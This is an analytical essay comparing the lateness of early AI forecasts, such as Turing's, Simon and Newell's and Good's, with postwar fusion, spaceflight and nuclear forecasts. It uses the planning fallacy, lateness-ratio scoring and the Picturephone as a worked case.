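# Early AI forecasts compared with postwar forecasts for fusion power, spaceflight and nuclear technology

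## The question and the explanations to be tested

Between 1950 and 1980, scientists and engineers publicly forecast thinking computers, fusion power stations, Moon bases, nuclear aircraft and fleets of supersonic airliners. Many of these forecasts included dates, so we can compare them with what happened. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" (quoted in a booklet on the history of fusion research by the International Atomic Energy Agency, IAEA 2008). On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from playing. He had prepared the address with Allen Newell,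 and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell 1958).

Simon's ten-year forecast took forty years to come true. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997, as the economics blog Conversable Economist recounts in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). The two decades in Bhabha's fusion forecast ended in 1975, and more than thirty years later the IAEA still described fusion as a topic of research.

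The question is whether early AI forecasters were unusual, as people often assume. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had encountered the view that AI has a record of repeated hype and that today's AI forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic as well. That inference is weak without a comparison to other fields. If physicists' and rocket engineers' predictions in the same decades were just as overoptimistic, the early AI record is mostly evidence about forecasting in general. The generic-bias explanation is that early AI forecasts failed because of a tendency all forecasters share, not because of anything peculiar to AI.

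### The technologies

Early AI research used the few large digital computers of the 1950s. Simon and Newell wanted programs to solve problems for which no known procedure guaranteed an answer. They relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow the search. By late 1957 they and J. C. Shaw had a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems. Another program played checkers fairly well, and several could play chess at a rudimentary level. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples.

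Nuclear energy comes from fission, which splits heavy atoms such as uranium, or fusion, which joins light ones such as deuterium, a form of hydrogen found in ordinary water. Fusion starts only at temperatures of millions of degrees, and in 1955 only an exploding atomic bomb supplied enough heat, according to Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955). Fission first generated electricity in the United States in 1951 and first fed a grid in the Soviet Union in 1954, according to the IAEA. Europhysics News (2008) traces the early optimism about fusion to fission's rapid success.

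The Soviet Union put the first man into orbit in 1961, and American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. In 1966, Time's *The Futurists* described a survey by RAND, an American research institute, in which 82 scientists agreed that a permanent lunar base and a landing on Mars would come before 2000.

Nuclear-powered ships, submarines and aircraft carry a small fission reactor in place of ordinary fuel. They have a long range because a reactor runs for a very long time on one load of uranium, but they need heavy shielding to protect the crew, which is a problem above all for aircraft. Supersonic airliners fly faster than sound, which roughly halves the time of a long flight, but they burn a lot of fuel and cause a sonic boom that is heard on the ground.

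### The planning fallacy

The best-known candidate for a shared bias is the planning fallacy. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named it in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the Pentagon's research agency. They observed that scientists and writers are notorious for underestimating how long a project will take, even when they have a long record of missed schedules. Later psychologists usually cite a 1979 paper with the same title.

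Their explanation distinguishes two kinds of information. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as the plot and style of a new novel whose sales a publisher wants to forecast. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. People rely on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable, and give too little weight to distributional information. When they plan, they therefore estimate how long each part of the job will take and add up the times.

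Adding up the parts of a plan leaves out the many small ways it can fail. A building opens on schedule only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather stays good. Each disturbance is unlikely, but at least one may well happen. Suppose a project faces ten independent hazards, each with a one-in-ten chance of causing delay. The chance of escaping them all is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. A planner who considers the hazards one at a time sees that each probably won't happen, and so expects to finish on time, though the odds are nearly two to one against it. According to Kahneman and Tversky, adding a safety margin rarely helps enough, because the padded estimate stays too close to the original.

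Psychologists now usually distinguish between the inside view, forecasting from the details of the case at hand, and the outside view, forecasting from how similar cases turned out. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributes overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view and to decision makers' strong tendency to treat each problem as unique.

Kahneman had seen the two views conflict in a project of his own. He belonged to a group that was writing a textbook, and one member, an expert on such work, gave much the same estimate of the remaining time as everybody else. Kahneman then asked him how other teams had done. According to Collins in *The outside view*, the expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that Kahneman's group was slightly below average. He had known about the other teams when he made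 his first estimate but hadn't connected their record with the question. The book took eight years and nobody used it. Kahneman conceded in McKinsey Quarterly that this informal survey fell short of a scientific standard, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence. Planners have since built a formal method on the same idea, called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005.

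In the same 1955 speech, Bhabha did look at a past case when he reminded his audience that Enrico Fermi had released atomic energy in a reactor less than fifteen years before. But this outside view rested on a single example, a technology that had developed unusually fast.

A more serious difficulty is the lack of past cases. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts are "essentially unique", with little or no history to draw on, and one of their two examples was the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000. The inventor of a thinking machine also had hardly any past cases, so it is odd to accuse him of neglecting them. For such forecasts, Kahneman and Tversky suggested changing the units. Costs in dollars are hard to compare across different technologies, but the percentage by which each project overran its budget is easy to compare. Lateness can be compared in the same way. The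 lateness ratio, the years an event took divided by the years forecast, puts chess and fusion on one scale. It is 1 for an event that arrived on time and 4 for Simon's chess forecast.

### The thesis study

The standard experiment came fifteen years after the paper. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked them to predict, as accurately as possible, the day they would hand them in. Each student also gave a date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and another assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator then recorded the actual dates.

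On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, a ratio of about 1.6. Only 29.7 per cent met their own best estimate, and fewer than half met their worst-case estimate, which averaged 48.6 days. The averages cover only 33 students, because four still hadn't submitted when the records stopped two semesters later, so the true ratio is somewhat higher. Old technology forecasts have the same problem on a larger scale, since some of the predicted events still haven't happened.

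The predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer generally did, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. A forecaster can therefore judge correctly which job is harder while misjudging how long all of them will take.

Buehler and colleagues tested whether students gave optimistic forecasts just to sound diligent. They asked a further 104 undergraduates to name a piece of coursework and a private chore they meant to finish within a week. Some of them knew that the researchers would check their accuracy, but their forecasts were just as optimistic as the others'. Coursework took 10.7 days against a forecast of 5.8, and chores took 9.2 days against 5.0. The students had felt 74 per cent sure of their coursework dates and met 37 per cent of them. In another study, 78 students thought aloud while forecasting. Plans for the task made up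 71 per cent of their remarks, and past experience of any kind made up 7 per cent.

Two further results matter for old technology forecasts. The optimism disappeared when the experimenters had students connect relevant past experiences with their forecast. And students who forecast when somebody else would finish guessed too late. So the planning fallacy, at least in these experiments, is optimism about one's own work rather than about the future in general.

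The planning fallacy seems robust. *Backward planning*, a later psychology paper, cites studies that found it in personal, academic and work tasks. The students' ratios of actual to predicted time ran from about 1.2 to 1.8, well below Simon's 4. Two large public works came closer. Planners in 1957 expected the Sydney Opera House to open early in 1963, and it opened in 1973, a ratio of about 2.7. In 1969 the mayor of Montreal announced a retractable stadium roof for the 1976 Olympics, and builders finished it in 1989, a ratio of 2.9. However, Buehler and colleagues picked both as famous disasters, and their third example, the Canadian transcontinental railway, has a ratio of only 1.4. On these figures, the planning fallacy accounts for the direction of the early AI errors but would not fully explain their size.

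### Five explanations

If the generic-bias explanation is right, lateness ratios should be similar in every field, including AI, fusion, spaceflight and aviation, regardless of who funded the work or what obstacles it faced.

Funding pressure would produce a different pattern of errors, with the worst forecasts where a promise helped to win money and better ones where it did not. This contrast should appear within a single field as well as between fields. Muehlhauser quotes Patrick Winston, who worked on AI at MIT and told Fortune magazine in 1982 that in the lean years his field had found itself "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Promoters of public works may likewise understate time and cost on purpose to win approval. Funding pressure can hardly be the only cause of late projects, because Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often underestimate time and cost even when they are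 penalised for it.

A third possibility is that AI was hard in a way that its founders could not see. Many of them thought that understanding great chess playing would amount to understanding human thought in general. Their programs worked on small problems, and they took each success as a first step towards a practical intelligent machine. The same methods then failed on larger problems, because the number of combinations to search grew explosively. John McCarthy, one of the founders, said in 2006 that "AI is harder than we thought". But every late technology is harder than its inventors thought, so this explanation is useful only if the ratios for AI are clearly higher than those for fusion or a Mars landing.

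The relevant difference might instead be between information technologies and physical ones. Reactors and rockets need new materials, enormous budgets and years of construction for each attempt, while a program can run on next year's faster computer. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued in 1963 that forecasts of science and technology are usually far too conservative, because people extend a straight line where growth is exponential. Muehlhauser, who quotes him, adds that a smartphone of 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704 that AI researchers used around 1960. If this difference matters most, AI forecasts should have done about as well as forecasts for computing in general, and better than those for energy and transport.

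Finally, the AI forecasters may look bad because people remember unrepresentative forecasts. The great majority of early AI publications gave no date for human-level machines, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason than enthusiasts to write one down. Only five of the 65 dated AI forecasts in the main collection come from the earliest AI scientists, too few to judge a whole generation by. Fusion has a similar problem. Bhabha's forecast is widely quoted, but Time reported that same month that some of the scientists around him in Geneva thought him highly optimistic. If selective memory is to blame, the gap between AI and the other fields should shrink once the comparison includes ordinary forecasts as well as famous ones.

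### Why similar lateness would not settle it

Similar ratios across the fields would fit the generic-bias explanation, but they would also fit others. Governments paid for nearly all of this research during the Cold War, so funding pressure may have pushed forecasts in every field in the same direction. Each field may also have had its own hidden difficulty. And if writers remember forecasts mainly because they failed, the famous forecasts in every field will look too optimistic, even if forecasters had no shared bias.

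A finding favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that similar lateness has an 80 per cent chance of occurring if the bias is generic and a 60 per cent chance if funders put equal pressure on all fields. Observing it would then raise the odds in favour of generic bias only slightly, by a factor of 80/60, or about 1.3.

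Differences in lateness ratios are also weak evidence that forecasters in different fields had different biases. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems describes a leading nuclear spokesman of the 1950s who held that any new technology took about twenty years to reach practical use, and that the fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns, would be no exception. This is an anecdote, but if everyone had reasoned that way, the bias would have been the same in every field and the lateness ratios would still have differed widely, because twenty years would be about right for an easy problem and far too short for a hard one.

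These explanations can be tested more sharply. If the planning fallacy contributes to the optimism, people who forecast their own projects should be more optimistic than informed outsiders who forecast the same projects. If money contributes, optimism should rise and fall with the budget. The strongest evidence against a bias common to all forecasters would be a field whose experts, with the same training and in the same decades, regularly predicted advances later than they happened.

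## How to choose and score old forecasts

Most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes. Muehlhauser observes in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that optimists list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly. Even if every example is accurate, such a list doesn't show how often forecasters were right.

To compare AI fairly with fusion or spaceflight, a scorer has to make the important choices before seeing the results. The scorer collects forecasts by a rule, notes each forecast's date, due date and exact words, and decides what would count as fulfilment. The scorer then classifies each claim as one about capability or deployment. After that, the scorer looks up what happened, computes a score and records which forecasts remain open.

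### Collecting by rule instead of fame

A good way to select forecasts is to choose the documents or people first, then take every usable forecast from them, regardless of how it turned out. Mullins (2018) did this in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study that Muehlhauser commissioned. He picked 17 reports, mostly from governments and international bodies, and his team extracted as many forecasts as it could, 769 in all. A forecast qualified if it had a time horizon of at least ten years, was old enough to check, came from an identifiable method and was specific enough to judge. The study plan was publicly registered, so readers could see where the final list of reports departed from it.

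Choosing forecasts because they are famous gives a very different sample. In 1955 Alex Lewyt, the president of a vacuum cleaner company, said that nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners would "probably be a reality" in ten years. The remark has become a standard item in lists of failed predictions, including ABC News' *The 7 Worst Tech Predictions of All Time* and two from the World Economic Forum, *10 predictions for the future that got it wildly wrong* (2016) and *5 times people predicted the future and got it really wrong* (2019). The website Fourmilab gives the New York Times of 10 June 1955 as the source of the remark.

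Lewyt held patents on scores of inventions, and his company sold two million vacuum cleaners in eight years, according to the Los Angeles Times obituary *Alexander M. Lewyt; Inventor Held Many Patents*. But he learned little from that work about how small a reactor could be or how much shielding it would need. N.Z. Press Association's *Home Heating by Atom* reported in the same month that Robert Ferry, who managed an American trade institute for boiler makers, also thought a reactor might soon heat a house, in his case one twice the size of a car battery and costing $1,500. Such remarks are useful evidence of what businesspeople hoped for in 1955, but they are salesmen's forecasts and shouldn't count as expert opinion on nuclear engineering.

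Including Lewyt would also distort the numbers. He forecast ten years and 71 have passed, so his lateness ratio is at least 7.1, compared with 4 for Simon's chess forecast. But his exclusion has to follow from a general rule, such as counting only people who had worked on the technology or studied it closely, because dropping the salesmen who were wrong and keeping those who were lucky would also bias the sample.

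### Fixing the wording and the test

Some old forecasts are easy to check, such as one from 1977 that put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon. Others are nearly impossible to check. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can mark this forecast right or wrong without choosing an accuracy figure that the forecasters never gave.

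Dates also need interpretation. When a forecast gives a range, Mullins measures the error from the midpoint. "Within ten years" sets a latest date, so the fair due date is the end of the ten years. "Within a generation" could mean twenty years or thirty, so an event that took 45 years would have a lateness ratio of 2.25 or 1.5. The scorer should report both ratios, because someone who already knows the outcome can easily pick the one that suits their argument.

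Deciding whether a forecast came true needs the same care, because a small difference in wording can change the result. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because developers had built some by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 failed.

Few old forecasters gave a probability, so a single miss proves little. If a forecaster meant that an event had an even chance of happening by a given date, it should happen later about half the time. Only consistent lateness across many forecasts is evidence of bias.

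### Capability and deployment

The flying cars illustrate the difference between two kinds of error. A capability error is a wrong forecast of when something could be done at all. A deployment error is a wrong forecast of how widely, soon or cheaply people would use a technology that already worked.

Capability and deployment also depend on different things. Baer (1978), in *Telecommunications Technology in the 1980s*, a paper for RAND, looked back at inventions such as electronic switching and satellite links, which engineers had developed reasonably well by 1964. He found that their spread had depended less on technical "ripeness" than on capital, regulation and compatibility with the existing network. He estimated that telecommunications technologies typically took twenty years or more to go from commercial introduction to saturation. An engineer could therefore be right about what a technology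 could do and still be decades wrong about when it would be widely used. If one field's famous forecasts are mostly about capability and another's are mostly about deployment, comparing the two fields mixes two different forecasting skills.

### The two scores

For a forecast with a date, the score is the lateness ratio:

R = (year achieved − year made) / (year due − year made)

For a forecast of quantity, it is the delivered share:

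D = amount reached by the due date / amount forecast

Mullins measures the error in years instead, so an event that arrives five years late scores the same whether the forecast looked ten years ahead or fifty. But Mullins counts a forecast as successful if the error is within 30 per cent of the forecast period, which means R must lie between 0.7 and 1.3. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event comes between 1997 and 2003. This test is simple, but it treats forecasts with ratios of 1.4 and 14 as equal failures.

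Ratios should be averaged on a logarithmic scale. If one event takes four times as long as forecast and another takes a quarter of the forecast time, the two errors are equally large and in opposite directions. But the ordinary average of the ratios, 4 and 0.25, is 2.125, which makes the forecasters look too optimistic by a factor of about two. This happens because the ratios for early arrivals all fall between 0 and 1, while those for late arrivals have no upper limit. In logarithms to base 2, the ratios become +2 and −2, which average to zero, equivalent to a ratio of 1.

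A few forecasts have a negative ratio, which has no logarithm. Forecasters in 1964 expected the military to be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, but the bazooka, which fits the description, dates from 1942. The formula therefore gives −22/20, or −1.1. Mullins's researchers reasonably suspected that they had misread the forecast. A negative ratio suggests a problem with the wording, and the scorer should set the forecast aside.

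The scorer also needs to record how firmly each outcome is established. Mullins's team generally looked for two independent sources and used a five-point scale to rate how much interpretation each verdict needed. Even so, the team could settle only 435 of the 761 forecasts it judged assessable.

### Open forecasts

An open forecast is one whose date has passed without the event. It has no year achieved, so its exact ratio can't be calculated yet, but the ratio is at least the years elapsed so far divided by the years forecast. Leaving open forecasts out would omit the worst misses.

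In an invented example, five forecasts made in 1960 each predict an event for 1980. Three of the events happen in 1975, 1985 and 1990, and the other two still haven't happened in 2026. Dividing the actual wait by the predicted wait gives ratios of 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 for the first three. Their geometric mean is about 1.1, so the field's forecasts look almost on time. The other two have ratios of at least 3.3. Including them at that minimum raises the mean to about 1.7, and it will keep rising each year that either event still hasn't happened.

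The median is more stable. When all five forecasts are sorted by ratio, the middle ratio is 1.5, and it stays 1.5 however late the two open events are. This works as long as fewer than half the forecasts are open and their minimum ratios lie above the median. If most of a field's forecasts are open, we can only put a lower bound on its median.

Mullins's method counts unrealised forecasts as failures in the success rate but leaves them out of the average error in years, because calculating that error requires the date a forecast came true.

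Lower bounds also depend on a forecast's age. A ten-year forecast from 1955 that is still open has a minimum ratio of 7.1, and one from 1975 has a minimum of 5.1. The 1955 minimum is higher because twenty more years have passed, so it doesn't show that the earlier forecaster was more optimistic.

### A worked case: the Picturephone

AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone network, developed a desk telephone with a camera and a small black-and-white screen. In the spring of 1969 it was testing 41 sets at Westinghouse Electric's offices in Pittsburgh and New York. *The Picture of the Future*, which introduced the system in Bell Laboratories Record that May, gave mid-1970 as the date for commercial service.

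AT&T presented the service in Pittsburgh on 30 June 1970, according to Digital Trends, which gives a lateness ratio of about 1. The forecast deserves only modest credit, because AT&T was predicting its own launch a year ahead and already had a working system. The long-distance part of the promise slipped. The Telephone Museum's *On This Day in Telephone History February 3rd 1969* says that AT&T had announced service between Pittsburgh and Manhattan as well as within them, but Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports that no long-distance service was available in 1970.

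Around the launch, company officials also forecast how many people would use it. Like Lewyt, they had a product to sell, but their company had designed and built the system, so they count as informed insiders. Invention & Technology reports forecasts of 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. The Early Television Museum also reports a forecast of a million sets in use by 1980. AT&T's own account, quoted in BizTech Magazine (2017), confirms the 100,000 figure for 1975, but Digital Trends puts it at 50,000.

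Demand was tiny. Pittsburgh had 33 sets a year after the launch and five by July 1974. BizTech Magazine puts the national total in the hundreds, mainly in Chicago. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* quotes a former AT&T employee named Noll, who also remembered sales of "only a few hundred". Gizmodo's *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was* gives lower figures of 100 subscribers in 1973 and nine by 1977.

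| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service begins | 1969 | mid-1970 | Began in Pittsburgh in mid-1970 | R about 1 |
| 100,000 subscribers | 1970 | 1975 | A few hundred at most | D at most about 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 sets | 1970 | 1980 | A few hundred at most | D at most about 0.05% |

The shares in the table assume a generous 500 sets. With nine sets, the delivered share for 1980 falls below 0.001 per cent. The sources disagree on the number of sets by a factor of more than fifty, but the Picturephone was a capability success and a deployment failure by any of their counts.

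Subscribers paid about $169 a month, according to Gizmodo, and could make video calls only to other subscribers. *Our love affair with the videophone* summarises a 2004 study in which Schnaars and Wymbs blamed the product's failure on its cost, a weak economy, the lack of other users to call and the lack of any real need for it. None of these is an engineering fault. Noll thought that AT&T's market research had been part of the problem, because staff report only the favourable findings once senior managers commit to a product.

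The case also shows why the scorer must define fulfilment first. *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services* points out that one company's service, such as the Picturephone, is more likely to fail than video telephony as a whole. *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (Young, 2020) notes that by 2020 people could easily make video calls with FaceTime, Skype and Zoom. If "Picturephone" meant any video telephone, and mass use began in, say, 2010, the forecast of a million sets was late, with a ratio of 4. If it meant AT&T's product, the forecast was never fulfilled. The narrow meaning is the better one here because AT&T was planning investment in its own network.

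### How the comparison goes wrong

Quotations repeated from memory tend to lose their date and context. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission in the 1950s, is famous for promising electricity "too cheap to meter", and some later writers took him to mean fusion. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the public and the power industry at the time never doubted that he meant fission, and in August 1955 he described fusion power as a "very" long-range prospect. A scorer who trusted the later reading would blame fusion researchers for an error about fission. Signs of misattribution include wording that varies and an earliest printed version from long after the supposed speaker's time. A quotation without a dated source from the period shouldn't be included in the sample.

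Some forecasts are conditional on funding. The scorer has to check whether the money arrived as well as whether the result came by the predicted date, because a forecast isn't tested if its condition isn't met.

Moved goalposts are harder to catch, since the person moving them usually believes the new test was the real one all along. The usual sign is a requirement that nobody wrote down before the event. One 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" in 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that could beat people at chess would count. If so, Deep Blue fulfilled the forecast in 1997, with a ratio of 0.92. If the machine must have general intelligence, the forecast was still unfulfilled in 2000. Both readings are defensible, so the forecast can't support a verdict on AI either way.

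Finally, several forecasts may have a single origin. Mullins dropped one of the 17 reports, the United Nations' Brundtland report of 1987, because it cited other people's forecasts and made none of its own. Popular collections also repeat forecasts secondhand. The University of Notre Dame's *Bad Tech Predictions*, for example, uses earlier lists of bad predictions as its sources. Identical figures or phrases suggest a shared origin, and scorers can avoid double counting by including only the earliest version. The forecast of a million Picturephones appears in several modern accounts but counts once, because it came from one company.

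## The AI forecasts of 1950 to 1973, scored

Turing (1950) made the oldest of the well-known AI forecasts, and one of the most exact. He described an imitation game in which an interrogator questions a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years, or around 2000, computers would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

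Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran controlled versions of the game about 25 years after that date. In their 2024 test, each judge chatted for five minutes with one partner and then decided whether it was a person or a program. Judges took GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, for a person 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real people and 22 per cent for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The 2025 test was closer to Turing's design, because each judge talked to a person and a program in the same session and had to choose between them. Judges picked GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, over the real person 73 per cent of the time and correctly identified the machine in the other 27 per cent. They picked LLaMa-3.1-405B, a Meta model given the same instructions, 56 per cent of the time and ELIZA 23 per cent.

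Either test gives a lateness ratio of about 1.5. The true ratio may be lower, because the standard was fairly easy. Judges in 2025 identified ELIZA as a machine 77 per cent of the time, only slightly above the 70 per cent limit, so a somewhat better trick program might have passed years earlier if anyone had run a proper test.

Turing also estimated how much memory the computer would need, using a measure equivalent to what we now call bits. The Manchester computer he was using had about 165,000 bits, and he estimated that about a billion would be enough, roughly 6,000 times as many. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, which computers had well before 2000. But LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each take up about 6.5 trillion bits, some 6,500 times his figure. A smaller program may be able to pass too, so this doesn't show how much memory the game requires. It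 does suggest that he underestimated both the difficulty of conversation and how much computer hardware would improve, and that the two errors partly cancelled out.

His paper also forecasts that by 2000 educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This forecast has no score because nobody can date such a change.

### Translation

In January 1954 Léon Dostert, a linguist at Georgetown University, used an IBM computer to demonstrate a program that translated Russian sentences into English with a 250-word vocabulary. Dostert said machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years, so his forecast was due by 1959 at the latest. In 1966 an official American review, quoted by Muehlhauser, found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any. The lateness ratio is therefore at least 2.4.

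How much higher the ratio goes depends on how good the translation has to be. Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that computers could already translate badly but well enough for a reader to get the general idea. By that standard, the ratio is at most 1.8. If the reader has to be able to rely on the translation without checking it, the ratio is probably above ten. This strictest standard is unfair to Dostert because his claim covered only important fields.

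Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, called language the graveyard of many well-financed translation projects. In his example of the difficulty, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, and "they" means the councilmen. If the sentence ends with "advocated revolution" instead, "they" means the women. A program translating into French has to choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun, and for that it needs information about councils and demonstrations that isn't in a dictionary or the rules of grammar. Dostert's small demonstration of machine translation could avoid this problem because he had chosen the sentences.

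### Simon and Newell's four forecasts

Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music that critics found beautiful, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

The chess forecast is the easiest to score. It was due in 1967 and came true in 1997, so its ratio is 4. Small changes to the dates hardly affect this. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* counts from the printed version of 1958, which gives 3.9. The forecasters were plainly talking about playing strength and had made an exception for rules that kept computers out, so Deep Blue's match win over the reigning champion counts, though a very literal scorer could reject it because Deep Blue did not take his title.

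The forecast missed by a wide margin. According to AGIRecord, the best programs of 1968 were still well below master level. Six years later, *Intelligent machines are on the way* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1974) rated the best as class B, an amateur grade. The Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon* quotes somebody who remembered laughing at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess". He was recalling it much later and misremembered the year as 1956.

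The way chess programs work helps explain the delay. Michie describes a program that looks ahead as many moves as it can, gives each position it reaches there an approximate value, and works backwards, assuming each player always chooses their best move. Because a typical position offers about thirty legal moves, looking one turn further ahead multiplies the work by about thirty, and looking four turns further multiplies it by about 810,000. Programs using a method that looked promising in 1957 could therefore improve steadily for decades and still lose to the champion.

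Checkers, a simpler game, gave early researchers better reason for confidence. Arthur Samuel's program eventually learned to play as well as a good county player and far better than Samuel himself.

The score for the theorem forecast depends on what "discover" means. On a loose reading, a computer only has to prove something important that mathematicians hadn't been able to prove. In 1996 a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, which gives a ratio of 3.9. On a strict reading, the computer also has to come up with the theorem, and the Robbins proof fails because a person had posed the problem. The same objection applies to the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI systems have solved more recently. If no result has qualified by 2026, the ratio is at least 6.9.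 The loose reading seems fairer by the standards of mathematics, where proving another person's conjecture is a major achievement, but it drops the requirement that the computer discover the theorem, which is half of what the forecasters wrote.

The music forecast has no usable test, because it has no criteria for which critics must approve or how many. The psychology forecast was mostly a deployment forecast, because it was about what a profession would adopt. Most psychological theories still aren't computer programs, so the forecast's ratio is at least 6.9.

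Simon and Newell also expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". This is the most ambitious claim in the lecture and the only one of these forecasts without a date. Conversable Economist judged in 2020 that we were still some distance from that future.

### Machines as capable as people

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He reprinted the passage in 1965, and writers who date the forecast to that year put its deadline at 1985 instead of 1980.

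Muehlhauser thinks that people exaggerate this forecast. Simon also said that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, including some manual work in rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. Muehlhauser thinks this makes it less clear that Simon meant human-level machines.

But comparative advantage doesn't weaken the claim much. If a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and lays bricks twice as fast, its owner gains most by using it for accounts and hiring people to lay the bricks. Simon could therefore believe both that machines would be able to do everything and that people would still have work. He said the first claim was about technology and the second about economics.

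The technological claim was wrong. Machines in 2026 do much office work, but they still can't do everything people do, especially in unfamiliar physical surroundings. The forecast remains open, with a ratio of at least 3.3, or 3.0 if counted from the reprint. His economic forecast was much better, since people were still driving earth-movers and serving customers in 1980.

Muehlhauser quotes four different dates that I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, gave for something similar. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if anyone built one within a century, would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years. He was therefore also predicting that his lateness ratio would probably fall between 0.67 and 1.5. He expected such a machine to design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines were solving all the problems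 of science. In 1962 he predicted this explosion for 1978 and put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

By 1965 he was more cautious. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, and thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. In 1970 he moved the date to about 1994, plus or minus ten years. All four forecasts are still open, with ratios of at least 3.3, 4.0, 1.7 and 2.3. The 1965 forecast has the lowest ratio mainly because it allowed the most time. The forecasts are one man's changing opinion, so they shouldn't count as four independent errors.

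Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 20 to 30 years, the forecast was due between 1987 and 1997. Some may think the AI systems of the past few years satisfy it, while others will say it is still open. Either way, the elapsed time is about two to three times the forecast time. In 1961 he had said only that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within our lifetime, which is too vague to score.

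### The Life magazine quotation

Minsky probably never made the forecast that many histories of AI treat as the worst. In a November 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke, and within months it would be a genius.

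Minsky denied it vehemently and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation made up. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, also said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Muehlhauser found other errors that are easier to check. Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

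Minsky's own account isn't conclusive. He later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who liked to say that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser couldn't find Minsky endorsing that range before 1981. McCarthy was using a similar one by 1972, but that was two years after the article.

A disputed quotation from an unreliable reporter shouldn't be in the sample. Leaving it out matters because, with a due date of 1978, its ratio would be at least 7.0, the highest here. Darrach's claim that other researchers had asked for fifteen years has the same problem. So does the story that McCarthy founded his Stanford laboratory in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, which comes from a book Hans Moravec published 25 years later.

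| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, conversation test | 1950 | 2000 | 2024 or 2025 | About 1.5 |
| Dostert, machine translation | 1954 | 1959 | Not by 1966 | At least 2.4 |
| Simon and Newell, chess | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 4.0 |
| Simon and Newell, new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | 1996 on the loose reading | 3.9, or at least 6.9 |
| Simon and Newell, psychology | 1957 | 1967 | Open | At least 6.9 |
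| Simon, any work | 1960 | 1980 | Open | At least 3.3 |
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | 1959 to 1970 | 1978 to 2000 | Open | At least 1.7 to 4.0 |
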